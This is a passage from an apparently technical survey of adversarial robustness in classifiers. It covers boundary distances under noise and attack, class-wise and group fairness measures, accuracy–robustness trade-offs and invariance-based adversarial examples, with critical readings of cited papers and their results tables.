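The boundary with one class can be much farther away than the nearest counterfactual. In one of their examples, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The formula puts the boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack reached it at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a counterfactual in another class, the indri (a kind of lemur), at 0.024.

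Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that makes no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. A flat boundary achieves this limit exactly, so no other shape can keep the noisy copies further from errors at the same error rate. The theorem concerns the noisy copies, not the original image, which may be much nearer to an error or much further away. The five networks they tested were already close to the limit. To make noisy images much harder to attack, a developer would therefore have to reduce the errors in noise.

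Training results support the same conclusion. Adversarial training made networks more robust to Gaussian noise, and training on Gaussian noise moderately increased their robustness to attacks. Several published defences that hide gradients did not improve robustness to noise. A noise test is therefore an easy way to spot suspicious distances, but a defence that fails it may still work. One adversarially trained network for handwritten digits became more robust to small attacks but not to noise.

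The link is much weaker for changes that are not like Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tested 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. Adversarial training improved the average result, but on the most severe loss of contrast it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.7% to 55.3%. Both kinds of training also lowered accuracy on severe fog. Reducing contrast changes every pixel in a coordinated way, so it is an extreme case of Scher and Trügler's second reason. An ImageNet network trained on noise correctly classified 57% of images with the strongest Gaussian noise, but only 10% after JPEG compression added barely visible artefacts.

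The two papers are compatible. Ford and colleagues show that typical distances and error rates are correlated for several image networks under noise of equal strength in every direction. Scher and Trügler show that the robustness of a single prediction still can't be inferred from its distance, especially if the noise has preferred directions. An auditor concerned about sensor errors should sample those errors directly, which also takes far fewer predictions than a search like CERTIFAI's.

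### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary?

If an input moves at right angles to the shortest path to a flat boundary, it moves parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten classes, a linear classifier has at most nine boundaries around the predicted class, so a search for successive shortest paths, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, finds at most nine.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for such directions in real networks. They studied ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all the networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the prediction, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on, until they had 50 directions.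 The search reached 50 for every image.

They report accuracy at several lengths of change along each direction. Dividing by the networks' accuracy on unaltered images gives the number of images, out of 100, whose prediction survives a change of that length:

| Training | Length of change (ℓ2) | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 54 | 66 | 83 | 88 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
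| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 72 | 93 | 96 | 96 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 40 | 60 | 72 | 81 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 19 |

A change of 0.25 along the tenth direction still makes the ordinary network misclassify 89 of the 100 images. After that, the distances grow more and more slowly. The changes become visible at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

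Adversarial training moved the boundary much further away. The paper's abstract states that the distances shrank, but its results contradict this. The average distance the search found was at most 0.19 for the ordinary network and at least 0.64 for the adversarially trained one, more than three times as far, based on the area under the curve of surviving images in the first direction. Architecture made little difference to the ordinary networks, but the adversarially trained WideResNet had somewhat larger distances than the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

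Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance along 100 random combinations of the directions they had found. The distance rose smoothly as they included more directions, and they conclude from this that the boundary stays close throughout a large region and that adversarial examples are not isolated points. However, they counted only directions in which the boundary point was a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. For the ordinary network, this sometimes left as few as 40% of the directions. The boundary is therefore close in many combinations of these directions, but not all.

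They measured curvature for 50 images and ten directions each, using versions of the networks with smooth units. At every boundary point, the boundary bent towards the input in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more in the directions found by the search than in random ones. In the ordinary network, it bent away from the input on average, which should make noise errors rarer than the formula for a flat boundary predicts, but having many nearby stretches of boundary should make them more common. These effects may partly offset each other, which would help explain why the formula worked so well for Ford and colleagues.

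The adversarially trained network in Ford and colleagues' test fitted the flat-boundary formula worst, even though adversarial training made the boundary flatter. This may be because several flat boundaries lie at similar distances from an image. Paiton and colleagues usually found more classes near an image after adversarial training. If nine rival classes were all equally close, each would need to account for only about 0.11% of the noisy copies for the total to reach 1%. The nearest boundary would then be about 3.06σ away instead of 2.33σ, and Ford and colleagues observed a deviation in the same direction.

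## Do distances differ from class to class?

A classifier can have a large average distance to counterfactuals even when inputs from one class lie very close to the decision boundary. Computing separate averages reveals this. One can average by the class an input starts in, by the class it has to reach, or by both, which gives a table with an average for each pair of starting and destination classes.

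### The class-to-class table

The running example has one input in each class, so each entry in its table is a single distance.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (0, 0) | – | 2 | 1.2 |
| B, at (4, 2) | 2 | – | 3.05 |
| C, at (−2, 2) | 1.6 | 2.67 | – |

The distance from C to B is 2.67, although the pairwise formula gives 24/9.85 = 2.44, the figure used for this input earlier. The formula gives the distance to the line where B and C have equal scores. At the nearest point on this line, (0.23, 1.01), both classes score −5.28 and A scores 0, so the classifier predicts A. The classifier can predict B only where B scores at least as high as both A and C. The nearest such point is the corner (2/3, 2), where all three scores are zero.

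Only targeted distances have this problem. No third class can score highest before the input reaches the nearest pairwise boundary, because the input would then have crossed that class's boundary first. The minimal distances of 1.2, 2 and 1.6 are therefore correct.

The smallest number in each row is the distance needed to leave that class, so A is the easiest class to leave. A is also the easiest to reach on average, with a column average of 1.8, compared with 2.33 for B and 2.12 for C. C's average doesn't show that the shortest distance in the table, 1.2, is from A to C. For an airport that sorts bags into "safe", "check" and "dangerous", the most important entry is the distance from "dangerous" to "safe".

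With several inputs per class, the table can't replace the average minimal distance. Suppose one picture of a cat is at distance 1 from "dog" and 3 from "frog", and another is at distance 3 from "dog" and 1 from "frog". Both entries in the cat row are then 2, but the average minimal distance is 1, because each picture needs a change of 1 to leave its class.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) defines scores by true class and by target class for concept bottleneck models. These models first predict readable attributes, such as whether a bird has a curved beak, and then classify the bird from those attributes. The distances measure changes to the attributes rather than to the pixels.

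Sridhar sets up the right problem for a target class, which is to find the shortest change that makes the target beat every rival, but both formulas offered as solutions can fail. The pairwise formula incorrectly gives 2.44 for the distance from C to B. The other formula makes the target tie with all its rivals at once, so in the running example it always leads to the corner. This gives the correct distance from C to B, but gives 2.11 instead of 1.2 for the distance from the origin to C.

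The scores are averages of 1/distance, so inputs near the boundary dominate them. In the two models compared earlier, P has every input at a distance of 1.0, while Q has half its inputs at 0.1 and half at 2.5. Lower scores are safer, so P looks safer with a score of 1 than Q does with 5.2, whereas the average distance favours Q.

### The mean over classes and the minimum

De and colleagues compute a robustness score for each starting class k,

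score(k) = E[d(x, c*), with x in class k],

where c* is the nearest counterfactual in any other class. They then report the mean and the minimum of these scores over all classes. In the running example, the mean is 1.6 and the minimum is 1.2.

They recommend the class scores when errors on one class are particularly costly or when some classes are much rarer than others. Suppose 99% of payments are legitimate and lie at a distance of 2 from the boundary, while the fraudulent 1% lie at a distance of 0.1. The average over all payments is 1.98 and the mean over classes is 1.05. Only the minimum over classes, 0.1, reflects how little a fraudster needs to change for a payment to be classified as legitimate.

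Even when the classes are the same size, one class can move closer to the threshold without changing the overall average. The earlier one-feature classifier predicts "high" above 5. If the low points are at 0 and 2 and the high points are at 8 and 10, both classes have an average distance of 4. Moving the threshold to 3 lowers the low class's average to 2 and raises the high class's average to 6. The classifier still gets every point right and the overall average is still 4, but the minimum class average has halved.

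The minimum across classes matters more than the mean when an attacker can choose which class to start from, or when an operator has to guarantee some protection to every class. If a particular error is especially serious, the score for the class concerned matters most, even if it isn't the lowest. The minimum is also noisier than the mean, because the lowest of many estimates is often low partly by chance.

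### Which classes are weakest?

According to *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), Benz and colleagues first documented large differences between classes in adversarially trained image networks, and found that robust accuracy could vary by more than 30 percentage points across classes. Xu and colleagues (2021) then formalised this as the problem of "robust fairness". Their remedy, Fair Robust Learning, gives classes different weights and margins during training. According to *FERD* (2025), it adjusts these whenever the differences between classes exceed a set limit.

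Shah and colleagues measured class differences in 17 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks from RobustBench. For each image, they took the network's confidence in the true class minus its highest confidence in any other class. They set this difference to zero for misclassified images, multiplied it by √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 and averaged the results within each class.

They call the result for each image a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to a changed prediction. The running example contradicts this, because at the origin the usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives a confidence gap of 0.9999, so the bound would be 1.25, but class C is only 1.2 away. They also divide the raw scores by a constant that they tune, which changes the supposed bound without moving the boundary. Their numbers are therefore better read as a reasonable proxy for distance, with a rank correlation with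 RobustBench's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 0.66 before tuning and 0.87 after.

"Cat" has the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and "dog" has the lowest in the other four. "Automobile" has the highest score in ten. The networks were trained in many different ways, so Shah and colleagues suggest that this consistency comes from the data, for instance from how much cats and dogs look alike.

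They also conclude that more robust networks treat classes less equally. That conclusion depends on how one measures inequality, as four of the CIFAR-10 networks show. The Gini coefficient measures inequality relative to the average and is zero when all classes score the same.

| Network | Average score | Weakest class | Strongest class | Gap | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.335 | 0.654 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
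| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.652 | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.024 | 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.327 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.047 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.194 |

The conclusion is based on the gap between the highest and lowest class scores, which can be larger when all the scores are high. Gini coefficients support the opposite conclusion. Of the 17 networks, the five with the highest average scores have the five lowest Gini coefficients. Their weakest classes also score higher than the weakest class of any other network. Wu2020 has the smallest gap only because it scores low on every class. A user who needs robustness on cats would still do better with Augustin2020, which scores 0.218 on that class, than with Wu2020, which scores 0.062.

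### Which classes lie nearby?

A class score measures how close the boundary is but not which classes lie beyond it. Paiton and colleagues recorded the new label at each of the 50 boundary points they found around an image. For each starting class, they calculated the entropy of these labels, which is zero if all the labels are the same and highest if they are spread evenly over the other nine classes.

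After adversarial training, the entropy rose for eight of the ten classes, most for deer (1.41 to 1.98) and cat (1.56 to 1.97). If the entropies were computed with natural logarithms, the change for cat is like going from an even spread over 4.8 classes to one over 7.2. The entropy fell for ship (1.74 to 1.39) and bird (1.72 to 1.59). With ten images per class, small changes such as the one for bird could easily be due to chance.

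Paiton and colleagues take the more even spread as a sign that closeness to the boundary reflects similarity in meaning less than before. This complicates the explanation that cats score low because they look like dogs. In an adversarially trained network, a picture of a cat is also close to many other classes. The nearest may still usually be "dog", since the entropy covers all 50 directions and ignores the distance to each label.

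### Attempts to even out the classes

Most remedies change adversarial training. Balanced adversarial training, as *FERD* describes it, separates "source-class" from "target-class" unfairness, which roughly match the rows and columns of the class-to-class table. It adjusts the strength of the training attack for each class and pushes the resulting errors to spread evenly over the other classes. Another method, which Shah and colleagues credit to Jin and colleagues (2025), penalises a measure of the size of the whole robust confusion matrix, a table of how often attacks turn each class into each other class.

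*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) trains classifiers on soft labels, which spread some probability over several classes, and makes these labels smoother for some classes than for others.

It judges success by the robust accuracy of the worst class and by the standard deviation across classes divided by the average. The second measure can improve even if the gap between classes doesn't narrow. If two classes have robust accuracies of 40% and 60%, this measure is 10/50 = 0.20. If both gain 20 points, it falls to 10/70 = 0.14, although the classes are still 20 points apart.

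The worst-class figure is hard to measure when there are many classes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so a class with a robust accuracy of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. For that data set, the paper therefore reports the figure for the worst tenth of the classes instead of the single worst one.

### Social groups

Classes are the answers a classifier can give, and people in any social group may receive any of them. A classifier can therefore score well for every class even when there is a large difference between groups. In a loan example, De and colleagues report a minimum robustness score of 98% over the two classes. In their fairness analysis, the same model treated women worse than men, and unmarried women worst of all.

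In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) say a classifier has "robustness bias" if one group is significantly closer to the decision boundary than others, or significantly farther from it. They plot a robustness curve for each group rather than compare average distances, because the curve shows how many people are farther from the boundary than a given distance.

However, their summary score compares the areas under these curves, which are again average distances. So if P and Q were groups of people, Q would score as better protected, even though half of its members lie only 0.1 from the boundary.

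They tested five widely used networks that predict a person's age group from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. In all five, people labelled Black and people aged 40 to 60 were closer to the boundary than others, while people labelled Asian and children up to 15 were farther away. Other age groups varied from network to network. Nanda and colleagues conclude that both the data and the model contribute. (They also stress that predicting age from a face is a flawed task, and use it only to demonstrate the problem.)

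Pre-training probably contributes too. The five networks had been pre-trained on ImageNet, and after one pass through the new data, the direction of the bias matched the final direction in 82% to 84% of comparisons across all the data sets tested. On UTKFace, a network trained from scratch showed almost no bias after one pass, because its accuracy was still close to chance.

These differences are hard to measure accurately. Nanda and colleagues compared exact distances for a simple linear classifier with estimates from DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and randomised smoothing. Across 151 groups and classes, each attack matched the exact direction of the bias 125 times and smoothing matched it 101 times, while guessing would match it about 75 times. DeepFool's 26 errors are puzzling, because it should be almost exact on a linear classifier. Auditors should therefore be wary of small differences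 between groups.

### Does adversarial training or a fairness rule help?

Adversarial training can stop an attack from widening the gap between groups without closing the existing gap. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, predicted whether people in the Adult census data earn more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often men and women received a positive prediction. The table shows the difference between those two rates in percentage points, averaged over three runs. The fairness rule limits the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities during adversarial training.

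| Model | Training | Gap without attack | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 18.95 | 23.85 |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial | 18.48 | 19.18 |
| Logistic regression | Adversarial with fairness rule | 9.13 | 9.17 |
| Neural network | Ordinary | 18.64 | 24.22 |
| Neural network | Adversarial | 18.30 | 18.89 |
| Neural network | Adversarial with fairness rule | 10.04 | 9.59 |

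The fairness rule halved the gap but lowered accuracy under attack by 3 to 5 points, averaged over the two income classes. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the adversarially trained neural network recognised men 9.9 points more often than women under attack. With the fairness rule, it recognised women 9.8 points more often. The difference seemed to reverse for the logistic regression too, but its final value of 2.7 points is smaller than the variation between runs.

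These are differences in predictions, not in distances. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) connects the two, arguing that a rule that evens out accuracy between groups can push the boundary towards the data and so reduce the average distance. This doesn't always happen. In the one-feature example, moving the threshold from 5 to 3 left the average at 4. With a single feature, the average distance is smallest when the threshold is at the median of the data, so a fairness rule can reduce or increase it, depending on whether the threshold moves towards the median or away from it.

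### Burden, and two ways to read one distance

Burden is the CERScore taken over a social group. Sharma and colleagues measured it on the Adult data, using people whom a neural network had correctly predicted to earn $50,000 or less, and found how far each was from a prediction of more than $50,000. The burden was larger for people recorded as Black or as "Other" than for the remaining racial groups. The researchers conclude that people in these two groups would have to change more on average to get the better prediction, which could mean that the model is unfair.

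That conclusion needs more evidence. A group's burden depends on where its members start as well as on the model, so a difference could come from unequal education or working hours in the data. The model's reported test accuracy of 99.2% is also suspiciously high. About a quarter of the people in the data are high earners, so even if the model misclassified only high earners, its average accuracy over the two income classes would be about 98%. Rivas and Frank got 78% on this measure with their neural network. Their network is smaller and doesn't use sex as an input, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of 20 points.

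Sharma and colleagues also test individuals by searching for a counterfactual twice, first with race or gender fixed and then with it free to change. For one person, freeing race reduced the distance from 1.59 to 1.15, which they treat as evidence of unfairness. For another, it made no difference. This test gives more direct evidence than burden because the person's other circumstances are the same in both searches.

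Robustness bias and burden can lead to opposite judgements about the same distance. When people refused a loan are farther from the boundary, noise or an attack is less likely to change the decision, but they also have to change more to get approval. Nanda and colleagues would count a group of refused applicants as worse off if it were closer to the boundary, while Sharma and colleagues would count it as worse off if it were farther away.

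Averaging over a group's refused and approved applicants together can hide both problems. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least €40,000, and each of two groups has as many refused applicants as approved ones.

| Group | Refused applicants fall short by | Approved applicants clear the threshold by | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €2,000 | €10,000 | €6,000 |
| Second | €10,000 | €2,000 | €6,000 |

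The averages are equal, but the second group is worse off because its refused applicants need a much larger rise in income and its approved applicants could lose their loans through a small error in their recorded income. An auditor should therefore report the two distances separately for each group.

Whether a large distance is desirable when a loan applicant is refused depends on whether the refusal was right. If the applicant would have repaid the loan, the distance measures how much it takes to overturn a mistake, but if the applicant would have defaulted and is willing to lie about income, it measures how big the lie has to be to get the loan.

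## Is a larger distance always better?

A classifier that gives every input the same answer has an infinite average distance to counterfactuals, but it is useless. A badly lopsided classifier can also have a large average distance. In the earlier one-feature example, with low points at 0 and 2 and high points at 8 and 10, moving the threshold from 5 to 100 raises the average distance from 4 to 95, even though the classifier now gets both high points wrong. Counting the distance as zero for misclassified points only reduces the average to 49.5.

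An average distance means little without the classifier's accuracy. Even for an accurate classifier, a larger distance isn't always an improvement. The data limit how far the boundary can be from the inputs, and moving it too far from some inputs causes others to be misclassified.

### How the data limit the distance

If a classifier correctly labels two inputs from different classes, the straight line between them must cross the boundary, so their distances to the boundary can't add up to more than the distance between them. An input is therefore never farther from the boundary than from the nearest correctly classified example of another class. For the handwritten 4s and 5s that Fawzi and colleagues used, the distance to the nearest example of the other class averages 0.72, so a classifier that labels all the training images correctly can't have an average distance to the boundary above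 0.72 on them.

Simple classifiers may face a much lower limit. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w · x + b, Fawzi and colleagues prove that

ρ(f) ≤ ‖p₁m₁ − p₂m₂‖₂ + M(|p₁ − p₂| + 4R).

Here ρ(f) is the average distance, p₁ and p₂ are the two classes' shares of the data, m₁ and m₂ are their average inputs, M is an upper limit on the length of any input, and R is the error rate. (The theorem excludes classifiers with an offset b so large that every input gets the same answer.) If the classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors, the bound becomes

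ρ(f) ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₂‖₂.

This simpler bound follows from the distance formula. Each input's distance is its score divided by ‖w‖, with the sign reversed for the second class. The average of these distances is w · (m₁ − m₂) / (2‖w‖), which is at most half the length of m₁ − m₂.

The full bound is loose for classifiers that make errors. The linear SVM mislabels 4.8% of the training 4s and 5s, and all the images have length 1, so the term 4MR alone is 0.19, more than twice the measured average distance of 0.08.

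Fawzi and colleagues also give a bound for quadratic classifiers, whose score f(x) = xᵀAx is a weighted sum of products of features:

ρ(f) ≤ 2√(K‖p₁C₁ − p₂C₂‖₊ + 2M²KR).

The matrices C₁ and C₂ contain the average product of each pair of features within each class, and ‖·‖₊ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The symmetric matrix A must have both positive and negative eigenvalues, and K limits the ratio between the sizes of its largest and smallest eigenvalues. (The paper has M instead of M², which seems to be a slip because the score grows with the square of the input's length. It makes no difference for images of length 1.)

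Two classes can have the same average input but different average products of features. No linear classifier can then be accurate, but the quadratic bound does not rule out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

### Brightness and orientation

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with small square images that each contain one line, vertical in the first class and horizontal in the second. Pixels on the line have the value 1 and the others have the value 0. A small amount a is then added to every pixel in the first class and subtracted from every pixel in the second.

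In images of 25 pixels with a = 0.01, the pixel values add up to 5.25 in every vertical image and 4.75 in every horizontal one, so a linear classifier can get every image right by checking whether the sum exceeds 5. An attacker can bring a vertical image to the boundary by darkening each pixel by 0.01, a change with an ℓ2 length of only 0.05. No accurate linear classifier can have a larger average distance to the boundary, because the bound is half the distance between the two class averages, which are 0.1 apart.

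Turning a vertical line into a horizontal one takes a much larger change than the attacker's. The two lines share one pixel, so four pixel values must fall by about 1 and four must rise by about 1, a change of length √8 ≈ 2.8. The attacker's change is less than 2% of that and leaves the vertical line plainly visible.

The classifier is easy to fool because it relies on brightness, a weak feature that happens to separate the classes, and ignores orientation. A linear classifier has to rely on brightness here because, without the difference in brightness, both classes have the same average image and no linear classifier can separate them.

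A quadratic classifier can detect orientation. For images of four pixels, with x₁ and x₂ in the left column and x₃ and x₄ in the right, the score that Fawzi and colleagues use can be written as

f(x) = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

The quadratic classifier's output is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever the value of a. Its average distance is 0.71, compared with 0.02 for the best linear classifier at a = 0.01. Changing a line's orientation moves the image a distance of about 1.41, so the quadratic classifier's boundary is about halfway between the classes. The quadratic bound for this case is 2.04, which is larger than the distance between the two images, so it is of little use for predicting how robust a quadratic classifier will be.

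Fawzi and colleagues conclude that, among equally accurate classifiers, a larger average distance indicates that a classifier has learned a stronger concept. Their results for 4s and 5s fit this view. The five SVMs rank in the same order by accuracy and by average distance, and test error falls from 7.0% for the linear SVM to 0.5% for the most flexible.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. One possible reason is that the classes are too close together for any classifier to be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested this by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses some of ImageNet's classes.

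| Data set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

These figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if the perturbation budget is at least half the distance between them. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between training images is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

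Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two members of different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each point to the class with the nearest member. After a change of length r, an input is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly, apart from possible ties at exactly r.

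This proves that such a classifier exists, but finding it requires knowing every possible member of each class. A developer has only a sample, and a new photograph of a cat may be far from every cat in the training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect results on the whole distribution.

Their own networks show how hard it is to generalise from a sample. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, their most robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 91% of attacked training images but only 49% of attacked test images. Adding dropout raised the test figure to 52%. These networks could fit the training images robustly, so their main problem was robustness on new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion.

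Other researchers have proved that accuracy and robustness conflict for certain distributions. Yang and colleagues describe an example by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) that resembles the earlier pair of linear classifiers, one using many weak features and the other a single strong one. Suppose the strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Another 100 features each have a mean of 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.4 toward the other class swaps the two means, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% under the same attack.

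Yang and colleagues reply that this example doesn't resemble their image data. In the example, the weak features overlap between classes, and the proof requires a perturbation budget at least as large as the difference between the class means of these features.

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove a trade-off for a much broader family of distributions. They compare a classifier's error rate under attack with the lowest possible error rate without an attack. They show that the difference lies between half and all of the sum of two quantities:

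- the extra errors the classifier makes on unaltered inputs
- the share of inputs that have another predicted class within the attack radius r (1 − S(r) in the earlier notation, apart from inputs exactly r from the boundary)

Suppose class B is more likely than class A in a small region, and A is more likely around it. A classifier that predicts B there is more accurate than one that predicts A throughout, but its extra boundaries make nearby inputs vulnerable. If the region is small enough compared with the attack radius, predicting A throughout gives a lower error rate under attack.

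The trade-off theorem assumes that inputs occur throughout the whole space, that the probability of each class changes continuously but not necessarily smoothly, and that only a limited share of inputs have probabilities close to one half. In one example with a single feature and n training examples, the attack radius shrinks as n^(−1/2), and the best achievable extra error under attack shrinks as n^(−3/8). For any classifier that learns to classify unaltered inputs at the fastest possible rate, the extra error under attack shrinks only as n^(−1/3) in the worst case.

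Ignoring constants, these rates differ by a factor of n^(1/24), or about 1.8 for a million examples, so the conflict in this example is modest. Zhang and colleagues also show that some loss can remain even if the developer knows the distribution exactly, because an attacker can push inputs across a boundary where the classes meet.

The two sets of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data. Yang and colleagues assume a gap between the classes, while Zhang and colleagues rule one out. Benchmark images seem to have such a gap at the usual perturbation budgets. Loan applicants probably don't, since someone who will repay can have almost the same income as someone who won't.

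### When the prediction stays the same but the true class changes

Pushing the decision boundary outwards can also make a classifier keep its prediction when a change to the input changes its true class. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann et al., 2018) calls the changed input an invariance-based adversarial example.

They built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its output to an image. The network uses only part of its output for classification. They combined that part from one image with the unused part from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient search produced similar results on an ordinary ResNet-152.

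They placed no limit on the size of the change, so their results don't show whether a larger minimal distance makes this problem worse. A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019), reports that it can. Classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains why a larger distance can be worse. Let ε*(x) be the length of the smallest change to x that changes its true class. If Δ(x), the distance from x to its nearest counterfactual, is larger than ε*(x), the classifier keeps its old prediction for the nearest input with a different true class, and that prediction is now wrong. A certified radius larger than ε*(x) guarantees this mistake.

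They tested this on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, a program searched for a similar image of another digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like it, up to a fixed limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels for that image gave the same new digit.

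| Alteration | Successful |
|---|---|
| Changing a few pixels (ℓ0), by program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful ℓ0 alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. People labelled the unaltered digits almost unanimously.

The next table shows how often four networks agreed with people's new labels on the successful alterations. Binary-ABS is another defence designed to resist small changes.

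| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ∞ budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 budget 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often in every column. Some alterations exceeded the budget a network was trained for, so they don't count as attacks on that defence. But the network trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 was wrong on every successful alteration within that budget. The results for 0.3 are imprecise because only about 21 images were successfully altered, but the pattern is the same at 0.4, with about 37.

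Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network proven to keep the correct original label on at least 87% of test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On 100 images that a program altered within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the true label never changes within the limit.

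These results also show a limit of Yang and colleagues' measurements. People relabelled a fifth to a quarter of the images altered within a budget of 0.3, even though that budget looks safe when handwritten digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart. The distance between images in a data set can overstate how far each class extends, because the data set may contain none of the images in between.

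The lack of such images also explains how an overly robust classifier can do well on ordinary tests. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in this data set, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. A classifier can rely on that feature and withstand large changes without recognising the digit's shape. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but networks trained to withstand large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network.

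### Do people still recognise attacked photographs?

The digit experiment used much larger budgets than researchers use for photographs. However, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found a similar problem at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They attacked their best network with AutoAttack and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels, so people's accuracy on attacked images levels off at about 90%.

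They also trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula to predict how robustness grows with network size, data and image quality. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will also level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips.

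The agreement between the two estimates is suggestive, but the formula extrapolates far beyond the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues' best network achieved. The share of invalid images also depends on which network the attacker targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily. That fits Augustin and colleagues' finding that changes to such a network's inputs produce visible features of the new class.

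Benchmarks may therefore understate how well the most robust networks do. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network fails on 26% of attacked images. If those failures include all the invalid images, people would also reject the original label for nearly 40% of the failures. Increasing the minimal distance for the invalid images would make the network less accurate by human standards.

Later work accepts this distinction without measuring it again. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) call a change that would also alter a person's answer "image counterfeiting" and exclude it from their definition of an attack. Their method adds noise to an image and then smooths it while preserving the edges. It helped large networks less than small ones, which they suggest may be because of the 90% ceiling or because large networks already learn a similar kind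 of filtering. Their reported robust accuracy of 74.32% still uses the original labels, so it may count some counterfeit images as failures.

### What is the right distance?

For a correctly classified input x, the minimal distance Δ(x) should equal ε*(x), the distance at which the true class first changes. If Δ(x) is smaller, the classifier changes its prediction for some inputs that still belong to the true class. If it is larger, the classifier keeps the same prediction for some inputs outside that class.

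A classifier can have the right distance and still be wrong, because its boundary may be in the wrong direction. In the three-class example, the nearest point of class C is 1.2 from the origin. If the classes in that example are the true ones, a classifier whose nearest boundary is 1.2 away on the opposite side would have the same Δ at the origin but misclassify points in both directions.

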